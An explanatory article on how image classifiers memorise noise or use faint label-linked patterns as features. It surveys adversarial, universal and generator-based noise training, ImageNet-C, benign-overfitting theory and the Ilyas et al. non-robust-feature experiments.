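# Noise learned as features in deep networks, and adversarial noise generators as a countermeasure

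## What noise, features and noise generators are

A deep neural network that learns to classify images from labelled examples also learns some things a person would dismiss as noise. It can memorise random details of single training pictures, or rely on a faint pattern that happens to correlate with the label. One countermeasure is to train a second network, called a noise generator, alongside the classifier. The generator turns random numbers into noise for the training images. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's error and the classifier's weights to lower it. This might make the classifier tolerate noisy pictures, and it might also stop the classifier from using noise as a feature, that is, to predict labels. Evidence that a classifier tolerates noise does not show whether it has stopped using noise as a feature.

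### Images, classifiers and training

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so one image is a list of 150,528 numbers. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

A classifier is a function that turns this list into a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable weights, usually millions of them, written together as $\theta$. The cross-entropy loss on one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: about 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and about 3 when it is 5%. Training tries to make the average loss over the training set small. It does so by gradient descent, which works out how the loss changes with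 each weight and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

### Features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. For a picture, that number could be how furry it looks or the average difference between neighbouring pixels. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each feature $f$ rescaled to mean zero and variance one, the paper calls a feature useful if it correlates positively with the label, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. A model's own features are those it computes and uses for its prediction, whether or not a person would notice them.

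Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two features. The first, $f_1$, measures how pointed the ears are, and its usefulness is 0.6. The second, $f_2$, measures a faint checkerboard that one camera left on most of the cat pictures, and its usefulness is 0.8. The classifier adds the features with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Under the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues give, $-\mathbb{E}[y(w_1f_1+w_2f_2)]$, one step of gradient descent raises each weight by the step size times the usefulness of its feature, whether or not a person can see that feature. With a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ grows by 0.06 and $w_2$ by 0.08.

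The rescaling hides differences in strength between patterns. A network works on raw pixel values, so a strong pattern changes its weights more than a weak one. A pattern that is barely visible can still be strong in this sense, because small values at each pixel can add up over a whole image.

### Three things called noise

The signal is the part of the input that is associated with the label both in the training set and in new data. Researchers contrast it with "noise", a word they use in at least three senses, and a method that reduces one kind of noise may do nothing about the others.

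In the simplest sense, noise is the random detail in a single example. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) study an artificial dataset in which every example has two patches. One patch holds the signal, a fixed vector $\mu$ multiplied by the label. The other holds random numbers, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to the label. When a patch has more numbers than the dataset has examples, a classifier can fit every training label from the random patches alone. This is called noise memorisation, and it leaves the classifier guessing on new data. They prove that, for a small network, whether gradient descent learns the signal or memorises the noise depends on the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

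The checkerboard on the cat pictures differs because it recurs. It is label-linked noise, a faint or meaningless-looking pattern that correlates with the label, so using it lowers the loss. As long as new pictures come from the same cameras, the checkerboard meets the definition of signal, and using it raises the model's score on a test of such pictures. People call it noise because it has nothing to do with cats and stops correlating with the label once the pictures come from somewhere else. Label-linked noise overlaps with what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. These features predict the label, but a very small change to the input can reverse them.

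Common corruptions are forms of input damage that appear only after training, such as sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. They carry no information about the label, and a classifier can fail on them without having learned any noise.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. Two measures of its size are in general use:

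$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

The L2 size adds up the changes over the whole image, while the L-infinity size is the largest single change. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They limited their perturbations to an L2 size of 2,000 or an L-infinity size of 10, small enough that people can hardly see them. Each limit is about 4% of the matching figure for the average image, which has an L2 size of about 50,000 and a largest value of about 250.

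The two measures can rank the same pair of patterns in opposite ways. A checkerboard that raises or lowers every number in a 224-by-224 image by 4 has an L-infinity size of 4 and an L2 size of about 1,550. An ear that covers 20 by 20 pixels and differs from its background by 40 has an L-infinity size of 40 but an L2 size of only about 1,390. The checkerboard is therefore larger by L2, even though nobody notices it. Cao and colleagues use L2 to measure strength in their signal-to-noise ratio.

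The L2 size of random noise also grows with the number of pixels. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each of $d$ numbers has an L2 size of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. For $\sigma=0.1$ on the 0-to-1 scale, this is about 39 on an image of this size.

### Adversarial training, and what the attacker may choose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed for one particular image so that the model errs on it. Adversarial training puts such perturbations into the training data and recomputes them at each step against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

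$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches an allowed set $S$, typically all perturbations up to some L-infinity size, for the perturbation of image $x$ that gives the highest loss. Researchers call this search an attacker, though in training it is only a calculation. The outer part changes the weights so that the loss is low even for that perturbation.

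No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in $S$ and changes every number in the image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result is outside $S$, the method moves it to the nearest point in $S$. It then repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues ran this from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. This is good evidence that the method finds about the worst perturbation gradients can find, though it doesn't rule out a worse one in an isolated spot.

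In the cat pictures, an attacker who may change each number by 8 can turn every +4 of the checkerboard into −4 and every −4 into +4. The checkerboard then indicates the wrong label, so in adversarial training any weight on $f_2$ raises the loss, and gradient descent removes it. The classifier can still use the ears, because their contrast of 40 is too large for the attacker to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as preventing a classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features. This account may not cover every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are perturbations that exploit blind spots in one model's weights and use no feature of the data.

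The attacker need not have a fresh perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes the model err when added to most images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, train against it by moving the maximum outside the average over the $N$ training images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

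Because the algorithm uses a single pattern for the whole dataset, it can refine that pattern from step to step, so training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

A third possibility is to let the attacker choose a probability distribution and then draw the noise from it at random. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, take this course in Adversarial Noise Training, where a generator with weights $\phi$ produces the noise:

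$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

The result is adversarial noise: random, but from a distribution that training has shaped to do as much harm as possible.

An attacker that chooses a noise distribution needs some restriction, or the distribution will collapse to a single point. The expected loss is an average, so it can never exceed the loss at the worst point, and an unrestricted attacker does best by putting all the probability there. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use a separate distribution for each image and prevent the collapse by rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Without that reward, their method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. By the same argument, one unrestricted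 distribution shared by all images would collapse to a universal perturbation. Rusak and colleagues prevent that by drawing the noise at every pixel independently from the same distribution, so the generator cannot produce a fixed pattern. Optimizing over distributions also has a mathematical advantage. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out, it makes the inner problem linear for any network, because the expected loss is a sum of losses weighted by their probabilities.

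For one and the same allowed set, the three attackers stand in a fixed order of strength:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\Big[\frac1N\sum_i L(x_i+\delta)\Big]\ \le\ \max_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_i L(x_i+\delta)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_i\max_{\delta_i}L(x_i+\delta_i).$$

Training against per-image perturbations does not remove the need to train against universal perturbations and random noise, because those are usually larger. Shafahi and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a per-image perturbation with an L-infinity size of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale is often enough to do considerable damage. Universal perturbations usually have a size of 10, and they could not train per-image robust models at that size. Random noise is even larger, since a standard deviation of 0.1 means typical changes of about 25 on the same scale.

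| Noise in training | How training sets it | What it acts on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | The researcher picks a distribution and leaves it alone | Damage at test time |
| One perturbation per image | Recomputed for each image at each step | Non-robust features, and so some label-linked noise |
| One universal pattern | Refined throughout training | Attacks with a single pattern |
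| A learned distribution | A generator trained against the classifier | Damage at test time |

None of these methods directly targets the random details of single examples, though fresh noise on every pass blurs those details and may make them harder to memorise. Generators for image-text models, speech, text and video belong in the last row. Some add noise to embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent an image region, a word or a sound after its first processing step.

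The checkerboard gives a reason for placing learned noise under test-time damage. To detect the checkerboard, a network can average all 150,528 numbers in the image with alternating signs, which gives 4. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 to each number typically shifts that average by less than 0.07. Noise that looks overwhelming to a person can therefore leave a label-linked pattern almost as detectable as before, provided that the pattern extends over the whole image and the noise is independent at each number.

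### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

"Local" and "global" can describe how far the structure of the noise extends within an image. Noise is local if its values are independent from pixel to pixel or correlated only within a few pixels, and global if it has structure across the whole image, as universal perturbations do.

The other use concerns the dataset. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, call ordinary adversarial training local because it perturbs each example separately, within its own neighbourhood. They argue that this pushes examples towards the decision boundary and distorts the shape of the data as a whole. They instead choose perturbations that make the distribution of perturbed images in the network's last hidden layer as different as possible from that of clean images. Another network, trained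 to tell the two apart, estimates the difference. This step doesn't use the labels, and every perturbed image stays within a set distance of its original.

A method can therefore be local in one sense and global in the other. Ordinary adversarial training allows patterns that span the image but works on one example at a time. Adversarial Noise Training uses noise that is independent between pixels, drawn from a distribution fitted to the whole training set.

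### ImageNet-C

The usual test for common corruptions is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 artificial corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 damaged versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur, weather and digital. The benchmark measures average performance across these corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case for a given model. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions.

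Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable label is correct. Rusak and colleagues average it over the five severities of each corruption, then over the 15 corruptions. They also give the mean without the three noise corruptions, because a model trained on Gaussian noise has already seen part of the test. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scores 76.1% on clean images, 39.2% on ImageNet-C and 42.3% on ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions. These figures imply about 27% on the noise corruptions alone.

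Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves proposed a different score, the mean Corruption Error. It divides the model's summed error on each of 15 corruptions by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Lower is better, so the score is easy to misread next to an accuracy.

Both scores weight every corruption equally, regardless of how often it occurs in practice. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also quotes an objection that the benchmark underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes the model has no information about a corruption, even after processing many examples of it. A camera in fog, for example, will keep producing foggy images.

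## How gradient descent comes to memorise noise

Learning the signal and memorising the noise can both bring the training loss close to zero, so the training loss alone does not show which has happened. Cao and colleagues followed gradient descent step by step on their two-patch dataset and worked out which of the two it leads to.

### The two-patch model

Each example in that dataset has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two patches of $d$ numbers each, in random order. The signal patch is $y\mu$. The noise patch is a vector $\xi$ of Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ and, for simplicity, no component along $\mu$. Noise linked to the label, such as the checkerboard on the cat pictures, would be part of $\mu$.

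The network has two groups of $m$ filters, $G_+$ and $G_-$. A filter is a list $w$ of $d$ weights. Its overlap with a patch is their inner product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. The network computes the overlap of every filter with both patches, replaces negative overlaps with zero and raises the rest to a power $q$ greater than 2. With $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)^q$, the output is

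$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{w\in G_+}\big[\varphi(w\cdot y\mu)+\varphi(w\cdot\xi)\big]-\frac1m\sum_{w\in G_-}\big[\varphi(w\cdot y\mu)+\varphi(w\cdot\xi)\big].$$

The network predicts the label $+1$ when its output is positive. Gradient descent changes only the filters, which start from small random weights. The second layer, which does the averaging and subtracting, stays fixed.

### One gradient step

With $N$ training examples, one step changes a filter in $G_+$ as follows:

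$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\Big[\varphi'(w\cdot y_i\mu)\,\mu+\varphi'(w\cdot\xi_i)\,y_i\xi_i\Big].$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label for example $i$. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as the network fits that example. The slope $\varphi'(z)$ is zero for a negative overlap and $qz^{q-1}$ for a positive one.

In the signal term, every example contributes a multiple of the same vector $\mu$, because the label appears twice and cancels. The contributions therefore add up, and the filter's overlap with the signal grows by

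$$\Delta(w\cdot\mu)=\frac{\eta}{Nm}\,\|\mu\|_2^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\varphi'(w\cdot y_i\mu).$$

In the noise term, each example contributes its own vector. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other: the inner product of two noise vectors is typically about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, while the inner product of one with itself is about $\sigma^2 d$. For $\sigma=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, that is 100 against 10,000. A step along one noise vector therefore hardly changes the overlap with any other, and for an example with the label $+1$

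$$\Delta(w\cdot\xi_i)\approx\frac{\eta}{Nm}\,\|\xi_i\|_2^2\;c_i\,\varphi'(w\cdot\xi_i).$$

This expression has no sum because the filter's overlap with a noise vector grows from only one example. Its overlap with the signal grows from all the examples together (strictly, from the half whose signal patch has a positive overlap with the filter). But each overlap grows in proportion to the squared length of its vector, and a noise vector can be much longer than the signal.

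### The threshold

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two lengths. A noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The number of examples and this ratio together determine which overlap becomes large first. Since $q$ is greater than 2, an overlap grows faster the larger it already is, and most of the waiting time passes while it is still small. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the overlaps start at about $\sigma_0\|\mu\|_2$ for the signal and $\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt d$ for a noise vector. The numbers of steps they need to reach a size of about 1 are then roughly

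$$T_{\text{signal}}\propto\frac{m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|_2^{q}},\qquad T_{\text{noise}}\propto\frac{Nm}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,(\sigma\sqrt d)^{q}},\qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\approx N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^{q}.$$

The first overlap to grow large enough makes the network's predictions on the training set correct. The factors $c_i$ then shrink, which slows the growth of the other overlap. Cao and colleagues prove that the difference in scale between the overlaps at this early stage persists for the rest of training.

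If $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is well above 1, the network learns the signal, and its overlaps with the noise vectors stay about as small as they were at the start. In this case, called benign overfitting, the training loss can become arbitrarily small, and so can the test loss, apart from a term $e^{-N^2}$. If $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is well below 1, the network memorises the noise, and its overlap with the signal stays near its initial value. The training loss still goes to zero, but the test loss doesn't fall below a constant, which is called harmful overfitting. The theorems don't cover a narrow band between the two cases.

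Suppose the power is 3, the signal has length 10, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The noise vectors then have length 100, so the ratio of signal length to noise length is 0.1 and its cube is 0.001. Multiplying this cube by the number of images gives the deciding quantity, which is 0.1 for 100 images, where the network memorises the noise, and 10 for 10,000 images, where it learns the signal.

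Suppose the initial weights have standard deviation 0.001, which makes the overlap about 0.01 with the signal and 0.1 with a noise vector. With 100 images, about 50 contribute to the signal term. Leaving out the factors common to both formulas, the signal overlap grows in the first step by $100\times50\times3\times0.01^2=1.5$ and the noise overlap by $10{,}000\times3\times0.1^2=300$. Relative to their starting values, the noise overlap grows 20 times as fast as the signal overlap. With 10,000 images, about 5,000 contribute to the signal term, and the signal overlap grows 5 times as fast as the noise overlap, again relative to their starting values.

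These calculations ignore constants and logarithms, including the factor of two between 20 and the 10 that the threshold formula implies. They illustrate the ratio, but the theorem does not cover them, because at power 3 the proof needs a dimension of order $m^4N^4$, and for 100 images $N^4$ alone is 100 million. The steep dependence on signal strength does carry over. At power 3, doubling the length of the signal has the same effect as collecting eight times as many images.

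### ReLU networks and wrong labels

Networks in practice mostly use the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, not raised to a power. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyse that case in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. They also flip each training label with a small probability $p$. No classifier can then have an error below $p$ on test labels flipped in the same way. The network also has to memorise something to fit the flipped training labels.

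The ReLU has slope 1 for every positive overlap, so an overlap does not grow faster as it gets larger, and the network can learn the signal and memorise the noise at the same time. The ratio of a filter's overlap with the signal to the sum of its overlaps with the noise vectors stays nearly constant throughout training, of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Flipped labels push the filters towards $-\mu$, but Kou and colleagues show that the factors $c_i$ of any two examples stay within a constant multiple of each other, so a large majority of correct labels outweighs the wrong ones.

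Whether the memorised noise does harm depends on how it behaves on a new image. At the end of training, each noise overlap is of order 1, which puts the signal overlap at about $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The noise patch of a new image is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones. Its overlaps with them are small, have random signs and add up to only about $\sqrt{N/d}$. Dividing the signal part by this and squaring gives

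$$\left(\frac{N\|\mu\|_2^2/(\sigma^2d)}{\sqrt{N/d}}\right)^2=\frac{N\|\mu\|_2^4}{\sigma^4 d}.$$

Kou and colleagues prove this threshold. When the quantity is above a certain constant, the test error exceeds $p$ by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the quantity grows. When it is below another constant, the test error is at least $p+0.1$.

For 100 images, the worked example now gives $100\times10^4/10^4=100$, well on the benign side, whereas the cubic network memorised harmfully on the same data. A new image produces a signal part of about 1 and a noise part of about 0.1. Changing the activation function can therefore reverse the outcome on the same data. The example is at the edge of the theorem, which needs a dimension larger than both $N^2$ and $N\|\mu\|_2^2/\sigma^2$ by some margin, and both are 10,000 here. Harmful overfitting still occurs with the ReLU if the signal is weak enough.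 For example, with a signal of length 5 and a dimension of one million, the quantity for 100 images is about 0.06.

Kou and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 20 training examples and a tenth of the labels flipped. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. At length 5 and dimension 100, the training loss went to zero while the test error settled at 0.1, the lowest possible value. This confirms the theory under its own assumptions and at a small scale.

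The threshold also applies to a task that no linear classifier can solve. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, combine two signal vectors, each with a random sign, and let the label depend on whether the signs agree. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, is right half the time on such data. The two-layer network learns the task when $N\|\mu\|_2^4$ is large compared with $\sigma^4d$.

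### Noise that differs between classes

In all these models, memorised noise never helps and can do harm. Xu and Chen (2025) argue in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that this describes real networks poorly. The theory predicts harmful overfitting wherever the noise is strong, but large networks rarely show it. Earlier experiments also found that memorising unusual examples improves accuracy on other unusual examples.

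Their explanation is that the noise in real datasets has a different shape in each class. Handwritten sevens, for instance, vary in slant and in whether they have a crossbar, while ones vary in other ways. Xu and Chen model this by multiplying fresh random numbers by a matrix $A_k$ fixed for class $k$. The noise still averages to zero, so it contains no constant pattern like $\mu$. But two noise vectors from the same class now tend to have larger overlaps, positive or negative, than two from different classes, so a filter that has memorised one crossed seven will also respond to the next one.

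The quantity that matters is what they call the noise correlation ratio. For classes $k$ and $j$ with $N_k$ and $N_j$ training images, it is

$$\Gamma_{k,j}=\frac{N_k\,\|A_k^{\top}A_k\|_F^2}{N_j\,\|A_k^{\top}A_j\|_F^2}.$$

The squared norm in the numerator is the average squared overlap between two independent noise vectors from class $k$, and the one in the denominator is the same average for one vector from class $k$ and one from class $j$. If $\Gamma_{k,j}$ is large for every other class $j$, the network classifies atypical members of class $k$ well, even when the signal is weak. In simulations with five classes, test accuracy was close to optimal when the ratios were high, even with almost no signal.

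If the variation within a class has a structure of its own, that structure recurs in new data and carries information about the label, so what this result calls noise is partly signal by the definition of signal. The theorem shows that a network can learn such structure by memorising single examples, but not that memorising details which never recur is useful. The definition of an atypical example is also somewhat circular, because it selects examples whose noise already has a large overlap with the trained filters for the correct class.

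Xu and Chen also tested the idea on real images. They scored each training image by how much its removal would reduce the spread of its class, measured by the squared norm of the covariance matrix. Scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects scored high. They removed a share of the images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained standard networks on the rest. Removing high-scoring images reduced accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones. This agrees with the theory, but the result would be the same if the unusual images contained ordinary signal that the typical ones lack.

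### Private training

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example, so it might be expected to prevent memorisation. Under it, changing one example can alter the probability of any outcome of training only slightly, by an amount that depends on a budget $\varepsilon$, where a smaller budget means stricter privacy. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to every gradient. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the two-patch model with the power activation.

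Private training learns the signal when $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ and $N\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$ are both at least of order 1, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. Privacy adds the second condition, which is stricter than the first when $\varepsilon$ is below $\mathrm{SNR}^{q-1}$, so a private network may need a stronger signal than an ordinary one. Privacy also does not prevent memorisation when the signal is too weak, since for $\mathrm{SNR}$ below 1 and $\varepsilon$ of at least 1, private training memorises noise wherever ordinary training does.

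Ding and colleagues ran simulations at power 3 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.6, where the new condition should start to matter at a privacy budget of about 0.36, ignoring constants. Private training with budgets of 5 and 1 closely followed ordinary training. With a budget of 0.2, the overlap with the noise no longer stayed below the overlap with the signal, but raising the signal-to-noise ratio to 3 restored signal learning. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, both ordinary and private training memorised the noise.

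The analysis leaves out gradient clipping, which practical private training uses to cap how far one example can move the weights. Since memorisation works through single examples, the theory may overstate how much of it happens in practice. The analysis also adds noise to the weight updates rather than the images, so the result does not directly apply to training that adds fresh noise to the images at every step.

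### From two layers to many

Cao et al. and Kou et al. both leave deep networks to future work, and several of their assumptions don't carry over to them. They fix the second layer. Each of their filters spans a whole patch, whereas a filter in an ordinary image network covers a few pixels and slides across the picture. They also put signal and noise in separate patches, but in a photograph the two share the same pixels, so the signal-to-noise ratio has no obvious value. The theory shows that gradient descent can memorise noise even when the training procedure has no flaw, and that more data and a stronger signal counteract this. It can't be used to calculate whether a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet overfits benignly, and because only one layer is trained, it can't describe how memorisation spreads across the layers of a deep network.

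*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) aims to give a more general account that covers networks that learn their own features. It divides what a network has fitted into a "signal channel" and a "reservoir". Label noise affects predictions for new inputs only if it is in the signal channel. On this account, benign overfitting occurs when the noise ends up in the reservoir. The theory covers wrong labels but not random detail in the images.

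### Random labels in deep networks

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) give some direct experimental evidence about depth in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. They split each network into an encoder, which contains most of the layers and turns an image into an embedding, and a projector, which has one hidden layer and turns the embedding into a label.

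To find out what the encoder had learned, they discarded the projector and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the nearest embeddings. This test, called probing, uses true labels but does not train the encoder further. An encoder with random initial weights already does better than chance on it, so the untrained encoder is the useful baseline.

| Probing accuracy of a ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
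|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmented images | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels, augmented images | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, memorising the labels made the embeddings worse than those of an untrained network. The damage increased with depth, with probing accuracy hardly changing in the earliest layers and falling to about chance in the deepest. With augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images), the same network still fitted every random label on the original images, but its embeddings were nearly as good as those from training on true labels without augmentation. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation. During this training, neither the training loss nor the probing accuracy improved for about 3,000 passes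 through the data, and then both improved quickly.

Layer-by-layer probing showed that the memorising took place in the projector. Throughout the encoder, the embeddings predicted the true labels better than an untrained network's did, and predicted the random labels no better than guessing. In the projector, this pattern reversed. The complete network was therefore still useless as a classifier, and using its good features required removing the last layers and having the true labels.

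Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the effect to limited capacity. When they gave every augmented copy of an image its own random label, the network could not fit them all within a fixed number of steps once there were enough copies. If all copies of an image share a label, the network can save capacity by mapping them to similar embeddings and memorising one label for the group. Their measurements are consistent with this. They computed the ratio of the average distance between embeddings of two copies of one image to the average distance between embeddings of different images. It was 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation and 0.68 with it, close to the 0.69 for true labels with augmentation.

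Another experiment ruled out the simpler explanation that augmentation just supplies more pictures of the same class. It replaced the augmented copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given that image's random label. Probing accuracy was only 12.4%, against 54.7% with ordinary augmentation of the same 1,000 images. With true labels, the different photographs gave the higher accuracy, 82.7% against 69.7%. Augmentation kept memorisation out of the encoder because the copies were variations of a single picture. However, the noise in these experiments was in the labels, and none of the augmentations added random noise to the pixels.

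## Experiments in which planted noise becomes a feature

A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show whether it relies on shapes or on faint patterns, because both predict the same labels. To separate the two, researchers add a small known pattern to every training image, train a new network on the edited images and test it on unedited ones.

### Useful features that a small change reverses

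Ilyas and colleagues started from patterns that ordinary networks already use. They call a useful feature robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation from an allowed set $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this average is negative. The checkerboard feature in the cat pictures is an average over the whole image with alternating signs. It equals 4 when the pattern is present and 0 when it isn't, so its standard deviation is 2 if half the pictures carry the pattern. An attacker who may change every number by 8 can move the feature by 8, or four standard deviations, which lowers the correlation from 0.8 to −3.2. If the ear feature is the average brightness of the ear patch, and it differs by 40 between pointed and floppy ears, with a standard deviation of 20, the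 same attacker can move it by only 0.4 standard deviations. Its correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the feature is robust.

### Cats labelled "deer"

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs by building a training set in which only those features pointed to the right label. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each training image so that this network would assign it to the next class in the list. The perturbations had an L2 size of at most 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical change of about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then labelled each image with its new class, so a person would see obvious cats labelled "deer", obvious deer labelled "dog", and so on.

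A new network trained on this set classified 43.7% of unedited test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. If it had relied on the shapes, it would have labeled a test deer "dog", but only 16.2% of its predictions followed that rule. The training images contained both the shapes and the perturbations, and the network relied more on the perturbations.

In a second version, each image got a random target class, so the shapes had almost no connection with the labels. Accuracy rose to 63.3%. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, the first version gave 64.4% and the second 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images.

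A control used perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images had 5.8% accuracy on the true labels, while 65.5% of its predictions matched the shapes. The result therefore depends on what the first network had learned, not just on the images being perturbed.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Only features that this network uses should then predict the label. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% under an attack of L2 size 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Much of the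 vulnerability therefore comes from the data, though the adversarially trained network was still far more robust, with 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

### Objections in Distill

The online journal Distill published several comments on this work, with replies by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In one, Gabriel Goh pointed out that small perturbations can also carry robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero, but shifting it towards the new label in every image raises this to 0.1, which is enough for a network to learn from. Goh's experiments confirmed that some such leakage occurs.

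But it can't explain the 43.7%. When every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature's agreement with the new label starts at −1, and the perturbation raises it only to −0.9. A network that learned this feature would do worse than chance on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed relabelling partly for this reason, and it makes the 43.7% stronger evidence than the higher CIFAR-10 score.

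Goh's other comment was that the definition counts a feature as useful and non-robust if it adds a robust useful part to a non-robust useless part, even though the useful part is just a shape. The reply concedes this. But in the relabelled set, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so the network would learn to associate the shape with the wrong label and would again fail on the test images.

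Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing that worked on ordinary images. These perturbations exploit a flaw in one network rather than a useful feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They defend the weaker claim that fixing such flaws would not remove the vulnerability to adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain.

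Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one, since a network can also reach reasonable accuracy by training on another network's wrong labels. The reply was that the effect persists when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network must be recovering the old one's features rather than its weights. Those features must also predict the labels of real photographs, or they would not help on the test set. This seems right, and it makes Wallace's explanation nearly the same as the original one.

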